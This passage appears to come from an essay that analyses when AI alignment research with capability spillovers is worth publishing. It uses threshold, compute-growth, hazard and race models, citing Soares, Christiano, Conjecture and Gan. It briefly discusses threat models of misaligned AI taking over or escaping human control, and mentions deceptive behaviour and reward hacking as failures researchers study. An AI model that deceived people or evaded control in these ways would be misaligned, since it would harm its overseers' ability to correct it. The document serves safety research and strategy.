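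The example is stark because it assumes AI arrives exactly one year after the serial work ends. Suppose instead that AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The chance that the serial work gets the 25 years it needs is then 62.5%, and publishing lowers this to 57.5% by bringing AI two years closer. If the parallel work was certain to get done anyway, publishing lowers the chance of success by five percentage points and gains nothing. But if the parallel work had only an even chance of getting done without publication, independent of when AI arrives, publishing raises the overall chance of success from about 31% to 57.5%. Soares's conclusion therefore depends both on some of the work being serial and on the parallel work not being a bottleneck.

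One reader of his post asked whether building AI also has a serial part. If it does, and alignment researchers' spillovers fall mainly in the parallel part, their work may barely change the arrival date. The same reader guessed that Soares thought little serial capability work was left. Another reader argued that researchers may not know which problems are serial until they have seen the results of parallel work, and that engineering can speed up enormously when enough people join in, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment wasn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew what solving it would involve even in principle. A further objection was that alignment may not need a complete theory. If a rough craft of alignment is good enough for one generation of systems, and those systems help people align the next, then the world faces a series of smaller thresholds rather than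 one large A.

The disagreement is older than Soares's post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has claimed that safety research is harder to divide among many people than AI research is. An answer in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* cites an interview in which Christiano appears to reject this.

### When usefulness and danger go together

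Wentworth accepted one part of the argument about the 95%. He believed that alignment requires a detailed understanding of nearly all the core parts of intelligence, so any team able to solve it could also easily build a powerful AI. If so, his work is most likely to matter for capabilities in the same worlds where it helps with alignment. If he ever regrets publishing something, it will probably be in a world where he might otherwise have succeeded.

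Some safety research can directly advance capabilities. Suppose a researcher runs small experiments in a closed environment to learn how an AI system can keep its goals while it repeatedly improves itself. Any self-improvement technique that works in the experiments would also be available to people who don't care whether the system keeps its goals.

This connection makes it easy to misjudge a and c. Suppose a theory paper has a one in ten chance of containing a real insight, in which case it contributes a = 1 and c = 15. Otherwise it contributes nothing. An author who assumes success when estimating the benefit, but allows for failure when estimating the harm, will compare an a of 1 with an average c of 1.5 and get a ratio of 0.67, far above an R of 0.1. The correct ratio is 1/15, or about 0.07, so the paper fails.

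The link between usefulness and danger can reverse the decision to publish even if the paper's expected a and c stay the same. Suppose that the race is close only in the worlds where this kind of theory works, and that the world fails by a wide margin in all others. If the spillover were independent of the insight, it would average only 1.5 in the close worlds. The paper would change the alignment total there by 1 − 0.1 × 1.5 = +0.85, and most of the spillover would happen in worlds that were lost anyway. If the spillover comes only with the insight, the change in the close worlds is 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.5. The author should therefore publish in the first case but not in the second.

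But the link can also be a reason for optimism. Soares was fairly positive about agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and pursue them, partly because any such research that did well enough to advance capabilities would probably have advanced alignment a great deal too. In the example, an insight with a = 3 would be worth publishing despite its spillover of 15. He still wanted these researchers not to publish large advances that were especially likely to bring AI closer. He also warned that unusual research, if it shortens timelines at all, is likely to shorten them by a lot, while somebody else would often have produced a mainstream result within months or years.

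Another participant in the privacy discussion accepted the risk for a different reason. They thought the world had a better chance if capabilities advanced through theoretical understanding than through trial and error, even if theory led to dangerous AI sooner. In the model's terms, theory would lower A because the resulting systems would be easier to align. Comparing a and c with A held fixed leaves out this benefit.

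### The pessimist's case for delaying everything

A person who sees almost no chance of winning the race through research may reject the comparison. The commenter who put the ratio model into symbols considered somebody so pessimistic that their only hope is a portal to dath ilan, a fictional civilisation far better than ours at handling such problems. That person should want to delay all research as long as possible, to leave the most time for a miracle. The main exception would be research likely to start a worldwide movement to take AI seriously.

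A more realistic miracle could be an international agreement to stop, or any other rescue whose chance depends on how many years pass and not on how much alignment research gets done. If that chance is 0.5% a year, the earlier paper with a = 0.2 and c = 1 reduces the chance of rescue by up to 0.05 percentage points. At the original probability density of 0.1 per unit, the paper's alignment progress added one percentage point to the chance of success, so the lost chance of rescue hardly matters. For a pessimist who puts the density at 0.001, the same progress adds only 0.01 points, and publishing does harm. The break-even density is 0.005, a twentieth of the original figure.

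This differs from Kosoy's random walk, in which the luck comes from research and a paper that advances alignment enough relative to capabilities can make up for the chances of lucky progress it removes. Under extreme pessimism, almost no ratio of alignment to capabilities progress is high enough, because extra alignment work has almost no value and any spillover into capabilities shortens the time left. The objection applies to every paper except those with no spillover, and those achieve very little.

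Some people conclude that alignment researchers should post nothing about AI except to persuade others to stop. On this view, each idea withheld lowers the risk a little, whatever everyone else publishes. That holds only if the idea would have spilled over into capabilities, and if the time saved by withholding it is worth more than the alignment progress lost. A researcher who thinks the race is close, or whose work has a high ratio of alignment progress to capabilities spillover, can accept the pessimist's reasoning and still publish.

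## How much a capability gain moves the arrival date

Under the publication rule, the harm from a paper is the alignment work that the world would have done in the time the paper removes. To apply the rule, a researcher has to convert the paper's capability contribution, c, into days lost. People disagree about how to do this, and especially about whether a small capability gain today causes a large loss of time later.

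### The dispute over compounding

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that even a small capability gain at an early stage could bring lethal AI much closer. Progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until researchers have exhausted the current approach. Conjecture drew a graph to illustrate the effect of lifting such a curve slightly early on. When a critic asked for equations and numbers, Conjecture gave an example about money. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and this compounds at 20% a year, the total ten years later will be higher by far more than $2 billion.

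The critic was Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. In the discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he replied that if capability grows exponentially, the arrival date moves by however long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain now, so there is no need to think about compounding. He also pointed out that the "small" gain on Conjecture's graph removed a third to a half of the remaining time. He thought an effect that large would require something like a training method that got the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 from the computing power used for its much weaker predecessor, GPT-2.

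Conjecture's own example supports Shah once we add a figure for total investment. Suppose the world invests $100 billion in AI and this grows by 20% a year. The extra $2 billion raises investment by 2%, which puts it about 40 days ahead of schedule. After ten years, the extra sum has grown to $12.4 billion and the total without it to $619 billion, so investment is still 2% higher and about 40 days ahead.

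Conjecture answered that the graph was only a reminder that effects compound, and that people find it hard to predict how large an effect their work will have. That is a fair warning about estimating c, but it doesn't change how c converts into time.

### Why faster-than-exponential growth gives the same answer

Conjecture's claim also fails under hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with capability, as long as the pace of progress depends only on the current level of capability. Another participant had thought the claim might hold in that case.

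Let E be the level of capability and f(E) the speed at which it grows at that level. The time needed to get from today's level, E₀, to the dangerous level, E*, is

T = ∫ dE/f(E), taken from E₀ to E*.

A paper that raises capability from E₀ to E₁ removes the part of this integral between E₀ and E₁, which is the time the field would have needed to make the same gain. Progress beyond E₁ is unchanged except that it happens sooner.

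In the following invented example, capability has to rise from 1 to 10, which takes ten years without the paper. The table shows how much time a 10% gain saves at the start (from 1 to 1.1) or later (from 5 to 5.5).

| How capability grows | Gain at level 1 | Gain at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| By a fixed amount a year | 1.3 months | 6.7 months |
| By a fixed percentage a year | 5 months | 5 months |
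| By a percentage that rises in proportion to capability | 12.1 months | 2.4 months |

Conjecture's worry is partly right if growth is faster than exponential, as in the last row. An early gain of a given percentage then saves more time than a late one, because the field would have taken longer to make the early gain. But a researcher who estimates how long the field would have taken has already accounted for this.

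### A 10% gain in effective compute

Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. A method that needs only half the computing power for the same performance doubles it. Successive gains multiply, while the threshold model adds them up, so we have to measure c in logarithms. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a 10% gain saves

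365 × ln 1.1 / ln g days.

The compute used to train frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from the research organisation Epoch AI. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A 10% gain in effective compute then saves 365 × ln(1.1)/ln(15) days, or about 13 days. A doubling saves about three months, and a 0.1% gain about three hours.

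The growth rate of training compute is fairly certain. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses 5x. The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. The same report gives a range of roughly 2x to 6x a year, from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with earlier ones they matched using less compute, and found yearly compute reductions of 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. Its researchers had little data and considered the method quite unreliable. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a still higher central figure, which one commenter thought too high, while also considering an estimate of 3x too low.

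| Training compute per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Time saved by a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2x | 8x | 17 days |
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 13 days |
| 6x | 6x | 36x | 10 days |
| 5x | 10x | 50x | 9 days |
| 5x | 60x | 300x | 6 days |

The highest estimates describe how quickly the cost of matching an old model falls. Some of that saving may come from training small models on the outputs of large ones, which does little to advance the frontier, so the first three rows are probably more relevant to the arrival date. Although the algorithmic estimates in the table differ by a factor of 30, the time saved differs by less than a factor of 3, because it depends on the growth rate only through its logarithm.

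The 10% may be harder to estimate than the growth rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the benefit of better algorithms depends heavily on the scale of training. An earlier estimate of the total efficiency gain over a decade was 22,000x, or about 2.7x a year, but the new analysis suggests that the gain could be as little as 20x for very small training runs. A gain measured in a small experiment may therefore be much larger or smaller in a frontier model. Progress is also very uneven, and a rate of 3x a year is an average over a few big jumps and long stretches of slower progress. At the scale of 2023's models, the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based, accounted for 72% of the measured gains (in logarithms).

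### When the calendar sets the pace

Chip factories and company budgets grow partly on a schedule that doesn't depend on the current level of capability. Suppose effective compute follows a schedule like this, and a paper's gain comes on top of it. The pace of growth at the arrival date then determines how much sooner the world reaches the dangerous level. A 10% gain made today brings that date forward by 13 days if effective compute is still growing 15x a year by then, by 17 days if growth has slowed to 7.5x, and by 32 days if training compute has stopped growing and only algorithms still improve, at 3x a year. If growth has sped up, the gain brings the date forward by less than 13 days.

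A slowdown in the growth of training compute is quite possible. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year, half as fast as the compute used for training. Developers have partly made up the difference by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year and could last a full year by around 2029, with an interval of 2026 to 2036. Runs longer than a year seem unlikely under current conditions.

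A capability gain can also leave the arrival date unchanged when that date depends on a fixed schedule. If dangerous AI requires a data centre that opens on a set day, and the algorithms will be ready by then anyway, better algorithms won't make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

The conversion fails in the other direction if a publication raises the growth rate itself, for instance by attracting sustained investment. If effective compute grows 16x a year instead of 15x, an arrival two years away comes 17 days sooner, and one ten years away comes 85 days sooner. In this case, Conjecture is right that an early change has a much larger effect later. The effect of money alone may still be modest. Christiano guessed, in the discussion of his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), that 2–5% more investment in AI would bring its arrival forward by one or two weeks.

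### The value of early and late months

Under the publication rule, a paper that increases effective compute by 10% must be worth more than 13 days of the whole alignment field's work. If 500 people work on alignment (an invented figure), that is about 18 person-years. At that field size, the threshold for a paper that increases effective compute by 0.1% is only about ten weeks of one person's work.

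But a day of alignment work may be worth far more at one time than at another. Christiano expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen once people have systems much closer to posing a risk, because those systems can exhibit the failures researchers want to study, such as deceptive behaviour and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers wanted). In a later exchange with Conjecture, he said that most of the safety community's work so far was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe.

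History gives this view some support. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against halting AI development, points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and sometimes ran toy experiments. The essay describes much of that work as a failure or as irrelevant to modern systems. The main reason to doubt that early time is worth little is Soares's serial research, because losing a year at the beginning delays it as much as losing one at the end.

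If Christiano's view is right, it matters a great deal which days a paper removes. As with the growth of the alignment field, this depends on whether the quality of alignment work follows capability or the calendar. If it follows capability, the paper removes 13 days at today's comparatively low value. If it follows the calendar, the 13 days are lost at the end, and at Christiano's ratio of ten to one, the paper would have to be worth about 180 person-years of present-day work instead of 18.

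The same reasoning makes publication harder to justify as systems approach the danger threshold. Publishing a 10% gain at that point removes some of the most valuable days, whichever assumption is correct.

### Results that others would soon have found

So far, the calculation has assumed that nobody else would have made the gain. Suppose another group would have published the same result six months later. Under exponential growth, capability is 10% higher for those six months and then where it would have been anyway. Unless dangerous AI arrives within the six months, the arrival date hardly moves. Publishing also frees the other group to work on something else, but if five people would have spent half a year on the result, that moves a field of 10,000 capability researchers ahead by about two hours.

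If growth is faster than exponential, the head start leaves a small permanent lead. In the last row of the first table, a 10% gain at the start saves about 12 months if nobody else would have found it, but about 17 days if somebody else would have found it six months later.

Replaceability reduces both a and c, so publishing a result that others would have found long before the arrival date does little good and little harm. Replaceability favours publication only when the capability part of the result is easier to replace than the alignment part. This is plausible because many more people are looking for capability gains.

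Christiano defended his own work by appealing to replaceability. He thought RLHF was becoming more important over time, but also more certain to happen without him. Conjecture objected that research is not an efficient market. Few people work at the frontier, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to others for years. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about this technique for a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then began to train models to reason this way, which made the models considerably more capable.

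The example shows that an easy idea can stay obscure for years. The time rivals take to match a finished system is easier to measure. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put open models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months in October. But developers of open models know what others have achieved and can read the published research, so they might need much longer to find an idea that everybody else had withheld.

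Conjecture also warned that if every alignment researcher relied on replaceability, their small accelerations would add up. This is a serious objection when the likely replacement is another safety researcher. Ten groups might each publish because one of the other nine would anyway, even though together they could have delayed the result by years. A group deciding alone should consider what everyone else will do, but a field choosing a common policy, of the kind Kosoy asked for, should consider what people outside the policy will do.

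Shah thought Conjecture had misread the purpose of the argument. Replaceability is a reason to think the harm from a spillover is small, but it doesn't justify working purely on capabilities, because justifying an acceleration requires a benefit to weigh against the harm.

### Slower progress now, faster progress later

The overhang argument is meant to identify such a benefit. An overhang is capability that existing models or hardware could already yield but that nobody has yet drawn out. Christiano argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He would also much rather see transformative AI emerge from a training run that costs $10 billion than from one that costs $1 billion, presumably because developers who are spending less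 have more room to scale up suddenly.

He later gave rough numbers for this. If AI looked a year more advanced today, dangerous AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because investment, chip production and the training of new researchers all take time and would speed up by less than a year. The world would lose a year now and regain half a year later, so it would break even if later years were worth twice as much for safety.

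More generally, if the world gets back a share r of the time it first loses, and late time is worth v times as much as early time, the net loss is 1 − rv of the time first lost. With Christiano's r of 0.5 and a v of 1.5, the net loss from a paper is a quarter of what the simple conversion gives. If v is 3 instead, the acceleration is a benefit in itself.

The share regained is a guess, and the evidence for it is weak. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where rapid catch-up followed an external interruption, such as a war or a ban, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which nobody broke between 1939 and 1947 and rose little until 1963. Jet engines, which had improved in the meantime, then raised it rapidly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. In separate,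 preliminary work on AI and other technologies, AI Impacts also found no sign that a large advance changed the rate of progress afterwards.

The historical cases are better evidence about bans than about withheld papers. AI Impacts suggested that catching up is rare because governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and talented people leave, and demand for the technology's inputs falls. None of this happens when a researcher keeps a training method private. Chips and budgets keep growing, and whoever finds the method later can immediately apply it with these larger resources. Christiano thought that withholding ideas like RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting was an especially poor way to delay AI, because developers can adopt them so quickly.

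Conjecture replied that nobody can clearly distinguish closing an overhang from discovering a new capability. Both give developers more to build on. Another participant in that discussion described a case in which closing an overhang would plainly be good. In it, pressing a button makes half of all the remaining capability research happen at once, and research then pauses until the world would have reached that point anyway. The arrival date stays the same, and safety researchers have better systems to study in the meantime. A real paper would come close to this only if somebody else were almost certain to close the overhang anyway, and if the early gain did not attract money or lead to further discoveries. But if the overhang is all that separates the world from dangerous AI, closing it is a disaster.

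The source of the acceleration matters too. A contributor to *Are short timelines actually bad?* noted that wanting smoother progress is a reason to favour speed only insofar as the speed comes from greater spending. Higher spending today leaves less room for a sudden increase later, while a more efficient algorithm leaves that room open and makes later spending more effective. The capability spillovers of safety papers are mostly algorithmic improvements, so the argument about spending does little to justify them. Justifying them depends on the claim that others would soon have drawn out the same capability.

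*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out, in discussing proposals to pause AI, that people who invoke overhangs tend to conflate the claim that slowing down does net harm with the claim that it helps less than it first appears to. In 2023 Christiano made only the second, weaker claim about AI progress as a whole. He thought that accelerating it had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, while Conjecture placed the change at about GPT-2. Christiano added that he might well change his mind in retrospect if it turned out that really good safety work had begun only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks.

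## Models in which risk accumulates as capabilities grow

In the two-threshold model, the outcome depends only on whether the alignment work is complete when dangerous AI arrives. The model therefore omits any earlier harm, as well as the benefit of safety work that makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out.

Both omissions matter if AI can go wrong in several ways at several times. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that catastrophic risks from AI are not confined to a single moment. A country might start a war to stop a rival from building human-level AI. Years after somebody has built it, a small group might misuse a system that does exactly what it is told, or people might hand over so much control to AI systems that they can't take it back.

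### The capability frontier and the safety range

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes a developer's capability frontier from its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful AI the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range extends to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Danger begins when the frontier exceeds the safety range. Developers can avoid this by extending the range (safety progress), finding out where the frontier and the limit of the range are (risk evaluation), and holding the frontier back when necessary (capability restraint).

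According to Carlsmith, published safety research can extend every developer's range at once. A paper with a capability spillover also moves the frontier. Suppose the frontier is at 50 on an invented scale and the range ends at 53. A paper that adds 4 to the frontier and 2 to the range moves them to 54 and 55, which is still safe. A second such paper moves them to 58 and 57, so the frontier is now past the end of the range. The second paper still does no harm if developers stop at 57 until safety research catches up. There is no such restraint in the two-threshold model, where somebody builds dangerous AI as soon as the research makes it possible.

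Carlsmith calls this a toy model and lists what it leaves out, including differences in how likely and how severe failures are. The model works for any fixed standard of safety, such as a given chance of disaster, but it doesn't measure how much risk a developer runs by going slightly beyond what that standard allows.

### A model of the takeoff period

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies that risk in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which examines how a laboratory should divide its computing power. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The catastrophe it models is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

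The laboratory has a stock of compute, K, that grows steadily. It gives a share x to capability research, a share s to safety research, and the rest to customers. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

The function φ(F) grows with capability because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Gan sets ε to ½, so a laboratory needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast.

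Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/s₀).

Here s₀ is the usual safety share and σ is the amount that a month of research at that share adds. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a laboratory learns from watching its deployed models. The other half has diminishing returns, and doubling the safety share raises total learning by only about a fifth.

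The hazard, or the chance per month of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, which accumulates each month that a model of capability F is in use. The second, the step hazard, accumulates with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous however long it takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both by the same proportion, and adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves them. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H).

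*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan's companion paper, uses the same equation to examine the trade-off in slowing development. A slower laboratory faces more state hazard and the same step hazard, but safety research has more time to reduce both.

### The calibration and the main results

Nobody has measured these hazards, so Gan takes his main numbers from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. In that example, the takeoff period at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance would fall to 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats the capped case as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start and solves for σ. He gets 0.086, which means that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

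He assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally and that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development. Because progress accelerates, that half takes only the last three months. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start of the takeoff period to 1.20 at the end, a rate at which catastrophe within a month would be about 70% likely. At full speed, capability research gets 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%.

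Gan then asks how much a regulator can improve safety if customers may lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period.

| Use of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% |
| Safety share raised to 14.8% throughout, at customers' expense | 57.7% |
| Safety share high at first and then reduced, at customers' expense | 51.0% |
| The same, with cuts to capability research where they help most | 50.1% |

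The best schedule gives safety research more than a third of compute at the start and returns it to 5% halfway through capability development. Early safety work protects against nearly all of the danger, and it takes little compute from customers because the laboratory has less to give them at that stage. Cutting capability research lowers the risk only slightly further at this budget, but at six times the budget it lowers the risk from 30% to 21%, even if customers could use all the compute that capability research frees at the end.

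These are new preprints by one economist, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all of it. He presents the results as consequences of the AI Futures Project's judgments, but others put the danger much lower. The companion paper cites forecasters who gave misaligned AI a 25% chance of taking over by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the front-loaded schedule reduces it to 13.8%. A lower starting risk doesn't change who should give up compute, because it scales every hazard by the same factor. A lower σ matters more, and Gan acknowledges that treating the 40% judgment as a pause makes safety research productive.

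### Capability spillovers from safety research

In the main analysis, safety research has no effect on capability. Gan relaxes this when he asks what a regulator should do before knowing how safety research works. He considers 13 possibilities, three of them with spillovers. In those three, a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research does. The pace of research is then multiplied by

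[(x + 0.2s)/(x₀ + 0.2s₀)]^½,

where x₀ and s₀ are the full-speed shares. The formula leaves the full-speed path unchanged, so only extra safety research speeds things up. The figure of a fifth is an assumption, not a measurement.

The regulator must choose one fixed division of compute that meets the budget in all 13 cases. Gan picks the division that minimizes the largest "regret", which is how many percentage points higher the chance of catastrophe is than an informed regulator could have achieved. If customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end of the takeoff period, this division is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. The last column below is the risk minus the regret.

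| How safety research works | Risk with the fixed division | Risk if the regulator had known |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no spillover | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Baseline with spillover | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Benefits from growing compute, no spillover | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Benefits from growing compute, with spillover | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| Weak, loses value with stronger models, with spillover | 98.1% | 97.8% |

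The spillover does little direct harm. With the fixed division, it ends the takeoff period about six days sooner by Gan's equations and raises the risk by 0.6 percentage points. Safety research still lowers the risk from 75% to 58.7%.

The regret of 5.4 points has a different cause. When the takeoff period ends sooner, customers get the finished system and nearly all of the compute sooner. They therefore lose less from the fixed division than the regulator allowed for, and an informed regulator would use the difference for more safety research. In this model, a spillover is thus a reason to do more safety research, but only if faster AI counts as a benefit to customers. For someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophe, the earlier services have no value in themselves, and the relevant figure is the 0.6 points.

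Knowing whether there is a spillover would reduce the worst regret from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all. Gan attributes this to the budget, since spillovers change how much of it a given division uses, while productivity mostly changes how much good the division does. If customers can't use the compute freed at the end, the worst regret is 4.9 points, compared with 0.15 in the cases without spillovers. These figures assume that the regulator learns the answer for free and with certainty, and they only compare no spillover with a spillover of one fifth. They support measuring spillovers, but they don't show how much a rough measurement would help.

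We can also use Gan's results to estimate how much of safety research's benefit is lost through a spillover. With a constant safety share of 14.8%, moving compute to safety from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than moving it from customers, because it also slows development. Speeding development up by the same amount should therefore cancel about a quarter of the safety research's benefit, and a spillover that speeds it up a fifth as much should cancel about 5%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, even this small loss would disappear, because slower development would then increase the hazard.

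### Applying the model to a publication

Gan doesn't discuss publication. In his model, the laboratory carries out the safety research and gets the spillover whether or not anyone else reads about it. The calculations below apply his hazard equation to a finished paper and are not his own.

Suppose the paper adds a to the stock of safety knowledge and brings every later level of capability forward by d months. The frontier then reaches each level with σd less knowledge from other research. Together, these effects change the hazard still ahead, which we can call H_rest, by a proportion of about −(a − σd). The paper also removes d months at the current level of capability. If the state hazard there is q a month, after allowing for existing safety knowledge, the world avoids a hazard of qd. The step hazard remains, because the world still makes the same capability gains. So publishing reduces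 total risk if

(a − σd) × H_rest + qd > 0,

or

a/d > σ − q/H_rest.

In these units, the ratio test from the two-threshold model is a/d > σ, because σd is the safety work lost when the timeline shortens by d (Rc in the earlier notation). The test here differs only by including q/H_rest, the share of the remaining danger that comes from waiting another month. The next table uses Gan's full-speed scenario and a paper that brings everything forward by a week.

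| Month of the takeoff period | State hazard per month | Hazard still ahead | Cut in later hazard needed to pass the ratio test | Cut needed to reduce total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 1.39 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 15 | 0.053 | 1.04 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 17 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 2.0% | none |

At the start, the two tests give practically the same result. Current models are nearly harmless compared with later ones, so waiting a week does almost no harm and allows another week of safety research. If all the hazard were step hazard, the tests would give the same result at every stage. As in the earlier examples of accelerating progress, a capability gain of a given size removes more time if it comes early. In Gan's scenario, it removes 28 times as much at the start of the takeoff period as at the end.

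By month 15 the tests can give different results. A paper that shortens the period by a week and cuts later hazard by 1.5% fails the ratio test, because the lost week would have cut it by 2%. Publishing the paper increases later hazard by about 0.005. But the world also spends one less week using dangerous models, which lowers risk by about 0.012, so total risk falls. From about month 16, even a paper with no safety value would reduce total risk by shortening the period.

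The table assumes that compute growth happens earlier, along with everything else. This is the reverse of Gan's 12-month pause, during which compute does not grow. If compute instead grows on its original schedule, as it does in the rest of his model, a week saved at the start shrinks to two and a half days by the end. The required cut is then about 1.1% at the start and 1.2% at month 15, and a paper published in month 17 still needs no safety value.

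### Partial progress and the size of the effect

In the hazard model, even a small paper lowers the chance of catastrophe if it reduces the hazard at all, whereas in the two-threshold model a paper achieves nothing if the alignment threshold is certainly out of reach. If a paper cuts the total hazard, H, by a small fraction, the chance of catastrophe falls by about that fraction times H × e^(−H). A cut of a given fraction therefore helps most when H is 1, which corresponds to a 63% chance of catastrophe.

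| Chance of catastrophe without the paper | Fall in that chance if the paper cuts hazard by 1% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 points |
| 25% | 0.22 points |
| 75% | 0.35 points |
| 99% | 0.05 points |

As in the two-threshold model, a paper matters most to people who are far from certain of the outcome. But someone who thinks disaster is 99% likely should value the paper about as much as someone who thinks it is 5% likely, and neither should treat the paper as worthless.

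In the simplest two-threshold case, an alignment result is worth the same whenever it appears before dangerous AI arrives. In Gan's scenario, the publication date matters because each month without the result leaves some danger unreduced. The loss is small at first because so much of the danger comes late. A safety result without spillovers that appears in month 15 still protects against three quarters of the total hazard, but one that appears in month 17 protects against less than half. A researcher who withholds a result until the spillover no longer matters could easily wait too long.

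### Whether the danger ends

The advice to hurry in the last two months depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period. He justifies this by suggesting that an AI that surpasses human experts and is still under control could help align its successors. If the danger does end there, hurrying makes sense once the danger of waiting exceeds the value of more preparation, because the world reaches safety sooner.

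Gan also considers a case in which the state hazard continues from its final level after the takeoff period and declines only as safety knowledge grows. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is then 99.98%. Most of the hazard comes after the takeoff period, so H_rest stays large during it and q/H_rest never reaches σ. A paper that speeds up development therefore needs some safety value to justify publication at any point in the period. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give examples of misuse and gradual loss of control long after the first human-level AI, which are reasons to take this case seriously.

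Some of those dangers also don't fit the assumption that safety knowledge reduces all hazards equally. Better alignment does little to stop a country from attacking a rival that is about to build powerful AI, and a paper that brings such AI closer might provoke the attack. Gan's model has only one laboratory, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same framework to competing laboratories.

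## What publication does when rival developers respond

In the models so far, a publication changes what other developers can do but not what they decide to do. Real developers may change their decisions too. A company that learns a rival is close behind might cut back its safety testing to stay ahead, and a company that can make its models safe with fewer resources might use what it saves to develop them faster. An author who estimates a and c only from a paper's content will miss both reactions.

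How rivals react depends on what they learn. A paper can give them a safety method, a capability method, or evidence of how advanced its authors are, and often all three. If a company tests the instruction-following method on an unreleased model and publishes the scores, rivals learn how to make a model follow its rules, how to make it more useful to customers, and roughly how powerful the company's next model is. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists dangerous-capability test results, and techniques for drawing such capabilities out of a model, among the information that may be risky to share. Most formal models of AI races cover only what developers know about each other's progress.

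### Why knowing a rival's capabilities can increase risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

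Building a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival builds a safe AI, the others get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 0.5, a team can overtake any careful rival by dropping its own precautions, but if μ is 10, precautions rarely decide the race.

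We can work out what happens with two teams and e = 1. Suppose each team knows only its own skill, x, and expects a rival with skill y to choose a safety level of y/2. The rival's score is then y/2, so the team wins if y is less than 2(x − s). The chance of this is 2(x − s)/μ, and the team's expected payoff is

s × 2(x − s)/μ,

which is highest at s = x/2. It is therefore an equilibrium for each team to set its safety level at half its skill, since neither can do better by changing its own choice. A team with a skill of 2 or more takes full precautions.

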